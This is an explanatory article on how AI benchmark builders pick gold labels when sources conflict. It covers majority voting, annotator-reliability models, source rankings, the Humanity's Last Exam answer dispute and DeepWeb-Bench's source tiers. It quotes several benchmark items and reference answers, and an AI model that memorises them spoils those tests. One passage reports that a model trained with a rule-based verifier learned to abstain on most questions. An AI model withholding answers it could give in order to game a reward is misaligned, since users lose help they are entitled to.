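# Source precedence rules for grading AI model outputs when references disagree

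## How a model's answer is graded, and why references disagree

A source precedence rule, written before grading starts, determines which kind of source to follow when sources conflict. People who test language models need a rule like this because they usually grade a model by comparing its answers with a reference, which is an answer, document or record they have accepted as the standard. The references come from encyclopedias, archives, databases, scientific papers and news sites, which contradict one another fairly often. A test builder can handle contradictions by taking the answer most sources give, ranking the sources in advance, dropping the question, or keeping it and labeling it as disputed.

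Few researchers have studied how to choose between conflicting references as a subject of its own. Most of the evidence comes from related work on question-answering tests, automated fact-checking and merging conflicting databases, where papers tend to describe the choice in a line or two of the method section.

### From a question to a score

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, shows how basic grading works. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explains the process with a question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The reference is "Wout Weghorst". An automated grader, which is a program or language model that compares outputs with references, gives the model's answer one of three verdicts. In this case the grader is ChatGPT with written instructions.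 "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst", because any contradiction of the reference counts as an error. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, the verdict for abstention (declining to answer).

SimpleQA combines the verdicts into a main score, the harmonic mean of two percentages: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among the questions the model attempted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, got 28.9% and 44.5%, which gives 2 × 28.9 × 44.5 / (28.9 + 44.5) = 35.0. GPT-4o attempted nearly every question, got 38.2% of all questions right, and scored 38.4.

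Other tests set up the grader differently. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests the long-term memory of AI agents, the grader receives the question, the reference and the answer, and may output only "yes" or "no". *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of the knowledge behind early reading lessons, uses three judge models from three companies to grade each short answer and takes the majority verdict.

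What these graders measure is agreement with the reference. Two judge instructions in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) make this plain. A judge without a reference has to rate how truthful the answer is. A judge with one learns that the reference is "known to be correct" and has to rate only consistency with it. (Work on summaries has a related distinction, which Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous*, draw in a footnote, between reference faithfulness, or support in the supplied document, and factual correctness, or truth.)

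Whether an answer matches the reference is an imperfect guide to whether it is true. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) took 998 answers from EVOUNA, an existing collection of graded answers, and had annotators check the facts behind 400 of them. By their weighted estimate, about 30% of the answers marked incorrect in EVOUNA were factually correct, while only about 4% of those marked correct were factually incorrect. So a match with the reference is good evidence that an answer is true, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is false.

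### From a score to a reward

Developers can also use the same verdict to train a model. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide for developers, describes a tool that compares an answer with a reference and returns a number from 0 to 1. Developers could use that number to evaluate a model or as the reward in fine-tuning. OpenAI is retiring the tool, but the method does not depend on it.

A verdict used for this second purpose is called a reward label. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the usual training loop. The training program draws a question, the model writes several candidate answers, and a verifier scores each one 1 or 0. The program then updates the model's parameters to make the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely. The reference affects the model only through these scores. Developers can also train a separate reward model to predict the verdicts and use its predictions as rewards.

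*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025; a different Wei) gives each of the three verdicts its own reward: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Its training method compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question, then raises or lowers the answer's probability depending on whether its reward is above or below that average.

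### Disagreement between sources, annotators and graders

A model's answer can fail to match a reference for any of three reasons. Sources may contradict each other, annotators may read the same source differently, or graders may reach different verdicts when comparing the same answer with the same reference.

All of these turned up in one audit of SimpleQA. Wei and colleagues had a new annotator answer 1,000 of the questions, and the automated grader marked 56 of the answers incorrect. Fifteen of those were the grader's mistakes. In six more, the annotator contradicted the source they cited, and in seven they answered only part of the question. The remaining 28 pointed to real faults in the data. The common ones were ambiguous questions, questions with more than one right answer, and reputable sources that contradict each other. For instance, history.com and Wikipedia give different dates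 for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve.

Careful annotators can differ too. Koupaee and colleagues discuss a news summary that mentions "Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The phrase could mean that Trump commented on both subjects, or that he commented on climate change, with Brexit as a separate item in the list. The source article supports only one reading, so two people with the same article can disagree about whether the summary is faithful. In the EVOUNA check, two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and a third settled 44 cases. Each annotator had looked up the facts alone, so some of the disagreement may come from conflicts between the pages they found.

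The clearest example is a question about how many UN Volunteers served in 2019. The original reference was 8,282, and the original SimpleQA grader marked a model's answer of 8,333 incorrect. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), Google's cleaned-up version of the test, changed the reference to accept anything from 8,199 to 8,365, and its grader marked the same answer correct.

Changing the grader used in training can change a model's behavior as well as its score. When the TruthRL team replaced their language-model verifier with a simple rule-based one, the model learned to abstain on most questions. It answered wrongly only 3.6% of the time but gave almost no correct answers, so its truthfulness score (the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones) was −3.6. With the language-model verifier, the model answered wrongly 19.4% of the time and scored 37.2.

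Confusing these levels leads people to fix the wrong thing. A panel of three judges evens out the quirks of any single judge, but it cannot supply a correct answer missing from the reference list. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* identified such gaps only because many models kept giving the same valid synonym. Feng and colleagues tested 26 answers that were factually correct but counted as wrong under the references. Judges with only the references gave them average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, compared with 0.65 to 0.78 from judges who also had independently retrieved facts.

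### Why sources conflict

Most of the examples below come from two studies. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected web results for 458 queries and had annotators sort the conflicts by type. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) compared what 55 stock-market sites and 38 flight-tracking sites showed for the same shares and flights in 2011.

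- Outdated information: pages of different ages put the number of countries with same-sex marriage at 35, 37 and 38.
- Different definitions or units: some flight sites report takeoff as the departure time, while most report the moment the aircraft leaves the gate.
- Copying errors: a travel site takes its flight times from a partner, and the partner's mistake then appears on both.
- Real scientific or political dispute: some medical pages recommend intermittent fasting for type 2 diabetes and others advise diabetics against it; two governments that claim the same island publish different maps.
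- Falsehood: one page dates the release of the fifth season of *Prison Break* to May 30, 2017, though it began on April 4.

The last example looks more like a mistake than a lie, since May 30 was the day the season ended. Cattan and colleagues found only five cases of misinformation in their collection, and they suspect that search engines push misleading pages out of the top results. But they chose queries likely to produce conflicts, so we can infer little about the web at large from their counts.

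The mix of causes depends heavily on the subject. Li and colleagues traced the causes by hand for 25 data items each in stocks and flights. For stocks, differing definitions explained 46% of the inconsistency, stale data 34%, and outright error 11%. For flights, outright error explained 56%. The samples are small and fifteen years old, but they suggest that no single cause dominates everywhere.

Some references only appear to disagree. A search for when Toyota "first came" returns 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles describe different events, such as the start of different company divisions and the release of early cars. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026) separates apparent conflicts, where studies disagree because they worked under different conditions (such as in different kinds of cell), from substantive ones. It resolves an apparent conflict by adding the missing condition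 to the question, so that a single answer fits. A disputed item is a question for which credible sources still give incompatible answers after this kind of rewording.

### A town with two founding years

Suppose a town's own archive gives its founding year as 1840. A national gazetteer, a directory of places, gives 1842, and three websites repeat the gazetteer. Four of the five sources give 1842, but there are only two evidence roots, the original sources that documents trace back to. These are the archive and the gazetteer.

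The town is invented, but the problem is common. Haas and colleagues counted 119 questions in SimpleQA about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of language models from the obscure facts they can recall, includes 557 factual questions about places, institutions and similar subjects, and founding years are the largest category. Small discrepancies are also common. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025), Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues collected 331 facts that other parts of Wikipedia contradict, and 23% of the contradictions were between numbers, often years, that differed by one.

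A test builder who wants to ask when the town was founded has to enter a gold label, the answer that the dataset treats as correct. There are four ways to do it:

| Way of labelling | Gold label | Grade for "1840" | Grade for "1842" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labelling: take what most sources give | 1842 | Incorrect | Correct |
| Source precedence: rank the archive first | 1840 | Correct | Incorrect |
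| Remove the item | None | None | None |
| Label the item as disputed | "Disputed", with both years on record | Depends on the scoring instructions | Depends on the scoring instructions |

An expert could also adjudicate, which means examining all the evidence and settling this one case. The result would still have to go into the dataset as one of the two years, a blank, or a dispute.

A model might also reply that the year is either 1840 or 1842. If the reference gives only one year, that reply would probably count as incorrect under SimpleQA's original definitions, because part of it contradicts the reference. It would count as not attempted under the revised instructions in SimpleQA Verified, because it never commits to one year.

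In training, the gold label determines which answers become more likely. If a model trained with the TruthRL rewards gives the four answers 1842, 1842, 1840 and "I don't know", and the gold label is 1842, the rewards are +1, +1, −1 and 0. The method subtracts the group's average (0.25) from each reward and divides by the standard deviation (0.83), which gives about +0.90, +0.90, −1.51 and −0.30. The update makes 1842 more likely and the other two replies less likely. If the gold label is 1840 instead, the same four answers get values with the opposite signs, and even "I don't know" gets a small push upwards, at +0.30.

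### Rules that nobody wrote down

Some developers state how they choose between conflicting references. Li and colleagues set their gold standard for stocks by a vote among five popular financial sites, and for flights they trusted the airlines' own websites. Applied to the town, the stock method would give 1842 and the flight method 1840. The pass criteria in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) are also explicit. An AI agent passes if, for example, it names a drug regulator's approval letter as the source it relies on and explains why the letter outweighs an older blog post.

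When a dataset has no written precedence rule, its labels still follow one in effect, often set simply by the choice of source. FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset whose annotators judged claims against Wikipedia, has no policy on contradictions within Wikipedia. According to one claim, the French nobleman François de Bourbon-Montpensier received a title in 1515, but a table elsewhere in Wikipedia dates the title's creation to 1492. An annotator will mark the claim as supported or refuted depending on which page they open. Semnani and colleagues estimate that 7.3% of the "supported" labels in FEVEROUS, or thousands of labels, depend in this way on which article the annotator used.

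SimpleQA's procedure looks stricter. Two annotators had to reach the same answer independently, and their sources had to come from at least two web domains. Neither condition ranks one source above another, but Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. Where Wikipedia and a less visited page disagree, both annotators were probably more likely to find Wikipedia's answer.

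Search ranking can also hide a dispute. For most of their queries, Cattan and colleagues gave annotators extracts from Google's top ten results. If the town's archive ranked eleventh, the annotators would see only 1842 and have no reason to suspect a dispute.

Reference answers can also reflect an annotator's habits. Haas and colleagues think that the same person wrote many of SimpleQA's near-identical questions, though OpenAI hasn't released the annotator identities that would confirm this. The Colombian questions make up 2.7% of the test. If one annotator wrote them all and took every date from a favourite website, and the second annotator found the same dates, that website became the test's authority on Colombian founding years even though nobody chose it.

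## Taking the answer that most sources or annotators give

Majority labelling gives the invented town a founding year of 1842, because four of its five sources agree on it. The person who builds the test doesn't need to know whether archives are more reliable than gazetteers, or defend an opinion about it. They only have to count how many sources give each answer, which is easy and produces the same result whoever does it. If the sources make their mistakes independently, any particular wrong answer will rarely get enough votes to win.

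### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet put that last argument into mathematics in 1785. His theorem assumes that a group chooses by majority between two answers, one of them correct, and that each voter independently picks the correct answer with the same probability p. If p is above 1/2, the group's chance of being right rises toward 1 as it grows. If p is below 1/2, adding voters makes the group less likely to be right, so a single voter does best.

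With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are. The second case can happen in three ways, each with probability p²(1−p). The total is

p³ + 3p²(1−p).

For p = 0.7, the majority of three annotators is right with probability 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, about eight percentage points higher than one annotator. The probability rises to 0.837 with five annotators and 0.922 with eleven. For p = 0.4, the majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time, which is worse than one annotator.

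Short factual questions usually have more than one possible wrong answer, which makes a wrong majority less likely. With only two possible answers, three voters who are each right with probability 0.7 choose the wrong one 21.6% of the time. If there are instead ten equally tempting wrong answers, one of them gets two or more votes only about 2.6% of the time. In another 19% of cases all three voters differ, so the test builder knows to investigate. Real wrong answers are seldom equally tempting, though. A founding year that is off by one or two will get more votes than a random year.

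### Estimating how reliable each voter is

Simple voting is easy to do and hard to improve on by much. However, *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of annotation practice, points out that it treats every annotator as equally reliable. The alternative is to give better annotators more weight, but identifying them requires knowing the right answers.

Dawid and Skene published the classic way around this in 1979. Their model gives each annotator a table of error rates, with one entry for every pair of true label and reported label. A program then estimates the tables and the true labels together:

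1. It starts with the vote shares. If two of three annotators call a claim "supported", the claim counts as two-thirds supported and one-third refuted.
2. It treats these shares as provisional truth and works out each annotator's error rates, along with how common each label is overall.
3. It goes back to each claim. For each possible true label, it multiplies how common that label is by the probability that each annotator would report what they did if that label were true. It then rescales the results to add up to 1.
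4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

A full table gives more information than a single accuracy figure. Suppose an annotator answers "refuted" for 60% of refuted claims and 5% of supported ones, and "supported" for the rest. A "refuted" answer from them then favours "refuted" by 12 to 1, while a "supported" answer favours "supported" by only about 2.4 to 1 (95% against 40%). A grader can also keep the final probabilities as a soft label instead of picking one answer.

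Database researchers apply the same idea to websites and other sources, and call it truth discovery. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015; not the Li who studied stock and flight sites) describes a two-step loop. The program takes a weighted vote on every fact, then scores each source by how well it matches the winning answers. The scores become the weights for the next vote, and the loop ends when the results stop changing.

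Their motivating example is the height of Mount Everest. The most common figure in a Google search was 29,035 feet, but they take Wikipedia's 29,029 feet as the truth, which is itself a source precedence rule. That figure is now out of date, because Nepal and China announced a new measurement of about 29,032 feet in 2020.

Another of their examples is small enough to work by hand. Three sources give birthplaces for six politicians:

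| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Equal vote | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland | Virginia | Virginia |
| Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai | Tie | Porbandar |
| Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya | Kenya | Hawaii |
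| Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York | New York | New York |

The equal vote settles five of the six birthplaces but wrongly puts Obama's in Kenya. The vote on Gandhi's is tied, so suppose a random pick selects Porbandar. Source 1 then matches two of the six winning answers, Source 2 matches five, and Source 3 matches four.

The next step turns these scores into weights. A standard formula for independent voters choosing between two answers is ln(a/(1−a)), where a is the voter's accuracy. It gives zero weight to a source that is right half the time and a negative weight to one that is usually wrong. Here the weights are −0.69, 1.61 and 0.69. Kenya gets −0.69 + 0.69 = 0 and Hawaii gets 1.61, so Hawaii wins. Virginia still beats Maryland, 0.92 to 0.69. All six answers are now correct and match those Li, Gao and colleagues list for truth discovery.

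But this success depends on the random tie-break for Gandhi's birthplace. If it had picked Mumbai, Sources 2 and 3 would have swapped weights, and the same arithmetic would have changed Washington's birthplace to Maryland and kept Obama's as Kenya. The result also depends on the weighting formula. With plain accuracy as the weight, Kenya would have beaten Hawaii by 1.00 to 0.83. A single tie matters much less when there are thousands of facts. Still, a program that starts from equal weights estimates each source's reliability from its agreement with the majority, so it works only if the majority is right about most facts.

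Majority voting needs a further refinement for questions with several correct answers. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) uses the cast of a Harry Potter film as an example. IMDB correctly lists three actors, Netflix lists only one of them, and an invented site, BadSource.com, lists two of them plus Johnny Depp, who wasn't in the film. Rupert Grint, who was in the film, and Depp each get one vote out of three. A majority rule therefore excludes both, and lowering the threshold to one-third includes both.

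A single accuracy score doesn't separate Netflix from BadSource.com either, because both score 1/2 on this film. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimate two rates for each source, the share of true facts it lists and the share of false ones it leaves out. Netflix lists 1/3 of the true facts and leaves out all the false ones, while BadSource.com lists 2/3 of the true facts and leaves out none of the false ones. A program that uses these rates can treat a name's presence on Netflix's list as strong evidence that the name is correct, and its absence as only weak evidence that it is wrong.

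### What dataset builders do in practice

Readers often can't tell which of these methods a dataset's builders used, or whether they had a fixed method. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract descriptions of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025. The papers frequently reported how annotators were recruited and how much they labeled, but often left out how disagreements were settled and how well annotators agreed, especially in studies that evaluate models. The search picked up papers with annotation terms in the title or abstract, so papers where annotation is a minor part may report even less.

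The stated rules differ between datasets. To check their language model, Kunilovskaya and colleagues built a gold standard from 41 papers. Two people annotated each task independently and discussed their differences, and a third settled any that remained. The annotators' agreement was only moderate, at 0.585 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa, even though they were reading the same papers.

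*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a revision of the academic test Humanity's Last Exam, relies less on majority counts. Two expert teams independently proposed repairs for each flawed but fixable question, and in-house experts chose or combined them. Questions that stayed unresolved went into a set marked "uncertain".

Suppose one annotator finds 1840 for the town and another finds 1842. SimpleQA required two annotators to agree, so under its rule the question would have no gold label. Kunilovskaya and colleagues would have the two annotators discuss the disagreement and then bring in a third person. Under the HLE-Verified procedure, in-house experts would pick a year or mark the question uncertain. A plain vote would need a third annotator, whose choice of website would probably determine the answer.

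### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

A public argument over one test, Humanity's Last Exam, shows roughly how much the counting rule matters. The test has 2,500 difficult questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI organised it and described it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026). They accepted only questions that leading models of the time failed, and offered $500,000 in prizes for the best ones.

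*Humanity's Last Exam*, a preprint by Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), gave each question one to three reviews in the first round, then required approval from organisers and expert reviewers. But reviewers did not have to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. This is risky in combination with the difficulty filter, because a model's correct answer will not match a wrong reference answer, so the mistake helps the question get in.

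In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that 29 ± 3.7% of the answers (a 95% confidence interval) directly conflicted with peer-reviewed publications. The audit combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a vetted subset, which has 149 entries according to its dataset page. Published papers contain errors too, so a conflict doesn't prove an answer wrong, but it does suggest that the answer is more open to dispute than the exam's rules allowed.

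One of the contested questions asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The reference answer is oganesson, an artificial element that scientists first made that year. This answer is sound if "noble gas" means any element in the noble-gas column of the periodic table, since only five atoms of oganesson have ever existed.

The auditors cited two kinds of evidence against it. Papers on the Earth's noble gases, including one from 2002, don't count oganesson as part of terrestrial matter. Oganesson also may not be a gas. *Oganesson: A Noble Gas Element That Is Neither Noble Nor a Gas* (2020) calculates that it is a solid at ordinary temperatures, with a melting point of about 325 kelvin (52°C). Chemists who agree on every measurement could still split over this question, because their votes would depend on how they define "noble gas" and "terrestrial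 matter".

The organisers replied that they had audited two samples of 200 questions before release, using students from leading US universities who solved the questions in full. Organisers, question writers and auditors then discussed each flagged error until they agreed. After the first round, the organisers removed or revised questions with similar faults. They estimate the remaining "expert disagreement rate" at 15.4% for the public set. If that figure comes from about 200 questions, sampling error alone is roughly five percentage points either way.

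The 15.4% covers every subject, and 41% of the exam is mathematics, so it isn't directly comparable with FutureHouse's 29%. The organisers also ran a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, a closer comparison, and found about 18% disagreement. The figure rose to 25% when they flagged every question on which even one expert dissented. They say this figure and method are close to FutureHouse's.

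So the counting rule alone moves the organisers' figure by seven points, nearly two-thirds of the 11-point gap between 18% and 29%. The other four points are about the size of the audit's margin of error, and the two groups may not have reviewed the same questions. The rule probably explains most of the difference in these subjects, though it may not explain the whole dispute.

The number of objections required to reject a question can greatly change the measured error rate. Suppose three experts independently review a sound question, and each has a 10% chance of objecting by mistake. A one-dissenter rule would wrongly reject the question 27% of the time, and a majority rule 2.8% of the time. If the question is flawed and each expert has a 50% chance of spotting the flaw, the one-dissenter rule catches it 87.5% of the time and the majority rule 50%. The one-dissenter rule therefore overstates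 errors when reviewers are careless, while the majority rule misses errors that take special knowledge to see. We can't infer the true error rate from either 18% or 25% without knowing how often reviewers make each kind of mistake.

The organisers' own defence fits poorly with simple voting. They say that in several cases one reviewer knew of something essential to confirming the answer, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. In those cases, a vote taken before the discussion would have gone against the best-informed reviewer. Their consensus procedure avoids this, but it also gives a say to the question's author, who knows the subject and has an interest in keeping the question.

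### When annotators share the same errors

The usual objection to voting is that annotators don't err independently. Another question from the exam asks how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine stays usable after opening in a sterile environment, and the reference answer is one hour. FutureHouse and an outside expert read the relevant US standard as saying that the one-hour limit covers vials and that staff should use an opened ampoule immediately. They traced the likely confusion to a slide on the website of California's pharmacy board, which also misleads AI research tools. Three annotators who all found that slide could agree on the wrong answer.

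Condorcet's formula can be adjusted for shared mistakes. Suppose three annotators are each right 70% of the time, but on half of the questions they all rely on the same page, so they are all right or all wrong. The majority is then right 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.784 = 74.2% of the time, and half the benefit of voting is lost. If they always rely on the same page, voting has no benefit. Websites that copy from each other cause the same problem. Learned weights can make it worse, since annotators who share a mistake keep agreeing and so look reliable.

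Defenders of voting can answer that it still has some benefit, since in this example the vote never does worse than a single annotator, however often the three rely on the same page. Dataset builders can also try to make the errors less alike by recruiting people with different expertise or, as SimpleQA did, by requiring sources from more than one web domain. The domain requirement helps less than it appears to, because pages on different domains can still draw on the same original evidence.

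A stronger remedy is to mix control questions with known answers in among the real ones, a practice that *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* describes. Control questions test annotators against an outside standard instead of each other, so they can expose a mistake that everyone makes. They catch only the kinds of mistake the builder thought to test for. Someone also has to decide the known answers, which brings back some of the expense and the judgement about authority that voting was meant to avoid.

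The exam's organisers used a version of the shared-error objection against their critics. They say some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outside reviewers often can't verify from the literature. They also say other reviewers looked for sources to support an open-ended answer when the task was to pick the most plausible of the listed options. If so, several reviewers can agree that an answer is wrong because they all searched the same literature or misread the task in the same way. That may well be true of some questions. But where the evidence is one contributor's unpublished experiment, the reference answer depends on that person's word, and adding reviewers won't help unless someone repeats the experiment.

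## Ranking the sources in advance

If a source precedence rule ranks archives above gazetteers, the invented town's founding year stays 1840 no matter how many websites repeat 1842. The hard part for the test builder is ranking the sources at the start, because the ranking must also work for questions nobody has looked at yet.

### The parts of a rule

"Prefer official sources" isn't precise enough. The town's archive and the national gazetteer could both count as official, so two careful people could follow the advice and get different years. A rule that reliably produces one label has to specify seven things:

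- Scope: which questions the rule covers and what their terms mean.
- Classes: the kinds of source, defined well enough that two people would sort a given source the same way.
- Order: which class comes first.
- Ties: what to do when two sources in the same class disagree.
- Dates: whether a newer source beats an older one, and whether that comparison comes before or after the comparison of classes.
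- Exceptions: when to set aside a source that would otherwise win.
- Silence: what the label is if no ranked source answers the question.

A rule for the founding years of towns might look like this:

1. Check that the question asks for the year of the town's founding charter. If it asks for something else, such as the first settlement, stop, because the rule doesn't cover it.
2. Collect every source that gives a year and trace each one to its evidence root. Keep one source per root.
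3. Sort the remaining sources into class A (records kept by the town or the state that chartered it), class B (reference works whose editors name their sources) and class C (everything else).
4. Set aside any source with a documented error about this date, and write down the reason.
5. Go to class A. If it gives no year, go to class B. Class C never decides.
6. If the sources in that class agree, use their year. If they are editions of one work, use the latest edition. If they still disagree, label the item as disputed.
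7. If neither A nor B gives a year, the gold label is "not available".

In the town's case, step 2 removes the three websites that repeat the gazetteer. The archive belongs to class A and the gazetteer to class B, so step 5 stops at the archive and the gold label is 1840. Changing the evidence shows what the other steps do:

| Change to the evidence | What decides | Gold label |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty more websites copy the gazetteer | Step 2 removes them | 1840 |
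| The gazetteer's editors publish a new edition, still with 1842 | Step 5 stops at class A | 1840 |
| The state finds its own copy of the charter, dated 1841 | Step 6 finds a tie in class A | Disputed |
| The archive has lost its founding records | Step 5 moves to class B | 1842 |
| Only websites of unknown origin give a year | Step 7 | Not available |

This rule uses dates only to choose between editions of the same work. If the builder compared dates before classes, the gazetteer's new edition would take precedence over a record from 1840, and the label would become 1842. The order of the criteria can therefore affect the label as much as the order of the sources.

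### DeepWeb-Bench: four levels of source

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPWEB-BENCH*, use a ranking in a test for AI agents that do research on the web. Each of the 100 tasks is a grid of eight companies or other entities against eight questions, which makes 6,400 cells to grade. One cell asks how much of the carmaker BYD's operating profit EU tariffs put at risk. The reference answer is a range of 6% to 9%, and the experts who built the task assigned each supporting source to a level:

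| Level | Kinds of source | Sources for the BYD cell |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Company filings, official disclosures, final regulatory rules | BYD's annual report; the EU tariff regulation |
| T2 | Research firms with published methods, formal statistical datasets | S&P Global Mobility's data on Chinese carmakers in Europe |
| T3 | Reputable media, investment-bank research | A Reuters report on the tariff ruling |
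| T4 | Blogs, forum posts, unverified social media | None |

A reference answer must be based on T1 or T2 evidence when it exists, though lower-ranked sources can add context. Of the supporting sources on record, 61% are T1, 24% are T2 and 15% are lower-ranked.

However, Xie and colleagues don't state that T1 overrides T2. They tag a cell "consistent" if independent sources agree within a tolerance, "single" if only one independent public source exists, and "divergent" if sources conflict. The reference for a divergent cell is either a range or one value with a note on how the experts reconciled the sources. In practice, the levels mostly determine which sources count, and experts judge between those sources when they conflict.

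For instance, one divergent cell covers the change in the average selling price of XPeng's cars over a year. Two authoritative sources give different prices because they define the market segment differently, so the reference is a range from −8% to −3%. MiniMax M2.7 opened both sources but gave only the higher figure, as if it were exact, and scored 0.

The test also has cells whose correct answer is "not available", because no authoritative source discloses the figure. One is for the gross margin on Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 chip, which Qualcomm doesn't report separately. Qwen 3.6 Plus answered 52.3%, citing a blog, and scored 0, as any exact figure would. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.5 for giving a range of 40% to 55% with an estimation method. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1 for answering "not available" and explaining why.

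One question in every task tests what Xie and colleagues call calibration, meaning how a model handles conflicting sources and missing figures. (Elsewhere the word usually means the match between how sure a model is and how often it is right, which these scores don't measure.) Nine models from the first half of 2026 scored as follows, out of 100:

| Model | Calibration questions | All questions |
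|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 34.16 | 33.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.14 | 31.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29.77 | 28.68 |
| GLM 5.1 | 29.56 | 28.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.89 | 27.97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.39 | 27.73 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 27.00 | 26.54 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 24.69 | 24.06 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16.39 | 16.79 |
| Mean | 27.73 | 27.17 |

The two columns are nearly the same, so conflicting and missing sources were about as hard for these models as the rest of the test. GPT-5.5, the top-scoring model, was also the grader. Its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample of 200 cells (Cohen's kappa of 0.82). Xie and colleagues don't report checking whether two experts would assign a source to the same level.

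### FlightFinder: ranking by how much a source records

Sources can be ranked by something other than authority. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) merges records from 128 collections into one database of 279,485 aviation accidents and incidents. It isn't an AI test, but a test builder who took reference answers from it would also adopt its ranking of sources.

The ranking has three levels, with national investigation authorities at the top. The middle level has the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, a hand-curated compilation, and MAK, the official investigator for several former Soviet states. Wikidata, the Aviation Safety Network and SKYbrary are at the bottom. Kolomiiets explains that the levels reflect how many useful fields a source fills in, not its legal standing, so an official body and a private archive can share a level. International rules give particular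 countries a formal role in each investigation, but the database doesn't record these roles, so no precedence rule could use them.

When records conflict, the database uses the highest-ranked record as a whole. If an authority lists two deaths and a compilation lists three, the database shows two, even if the compilation is demonstrably more accurate. If the authority's record has no death toll, the program takes it from the compilation. The one exception to the ranking is that the database lists an aircraft as destroyed if any record does.

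Publication dates don't affect which record is used. When two records of equal rank conflict, the program keeps the one it loaded first, except that for three authorities a final report takes precedence over an interim one, and an interim report over a preliminary one. Most ties therefore depend on the loading order, and another person would need to use the same order to be sure of getting the same database.

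The published database links to the overruled records but omits their values, so a user who suspects that the wrong death toll was chosen has to go back to the original sources. Disagreements in DeepWeb-Bench are easier to check because the record for each divergent cell includes a note on the cause.

### Older rankings in law

Lawyers have long used three maxims to resolve conflicts between laws: the higher law prevails over the lower, the later over the earlier, and the more specific over the more general. The maxims can themselves conflict, for example when an old treaty covers one river and a new treaty covers all rivers.

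The International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006) explains how the maxims apply in international law. Lawyers should first try to read the two rules as compatible. If that fails and one rule is superior, such as the ban on genocide, the superior rule applies. The Commission found no general answer for conflicts between a more specific rule and a more recent one, and left them to context. It therefore advised states to write clear and specific conflict clauses into new treaties and link them to a way of settling disputes.

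The Catholic Church's *Code of Canon Law* does have a general answer. A later universal law doesn't override an earlier law for a particular place or group unless it does so expressly. An administrative decision ranks below a law, so even a newer one has no effect where it contradicts the law, unless the competent authority has added a clause making an exception.

The Vatican also treats dates differently for different documents. If two equally specific decrees conflict, the later one takes precedence. If two equally specific rescripts (written grants of a favor that someone asked for) conflict, the earlier one usually takes precedence, unless the later one expressly mentions it. This is probably because a second decree is a change of mind, while an official who grants a second favor may not know about the first. The same difference exists among references. A company files a correction to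 replace its old filing, but whoever wrote a newer web page may never have seen the older source.

Ranking and voting can also work together. A Roman law of AD 426 gave authority to five classical jurists and required judges to follow the majority among them. If the jurists were evenly split, judges followed Papinian, and if he had expressed no opinion, they were free to choose.

For factual questions, a newer source deserves preference only if the fact has changed or if the newer author probably had better evidence. In law, it makes sense for the later law to win because a legislature can change the law by passing a new one, whereas a gazetteer's editors can't change a town's founding year by printing a new edition.

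### Medicine, Wikipedia and search

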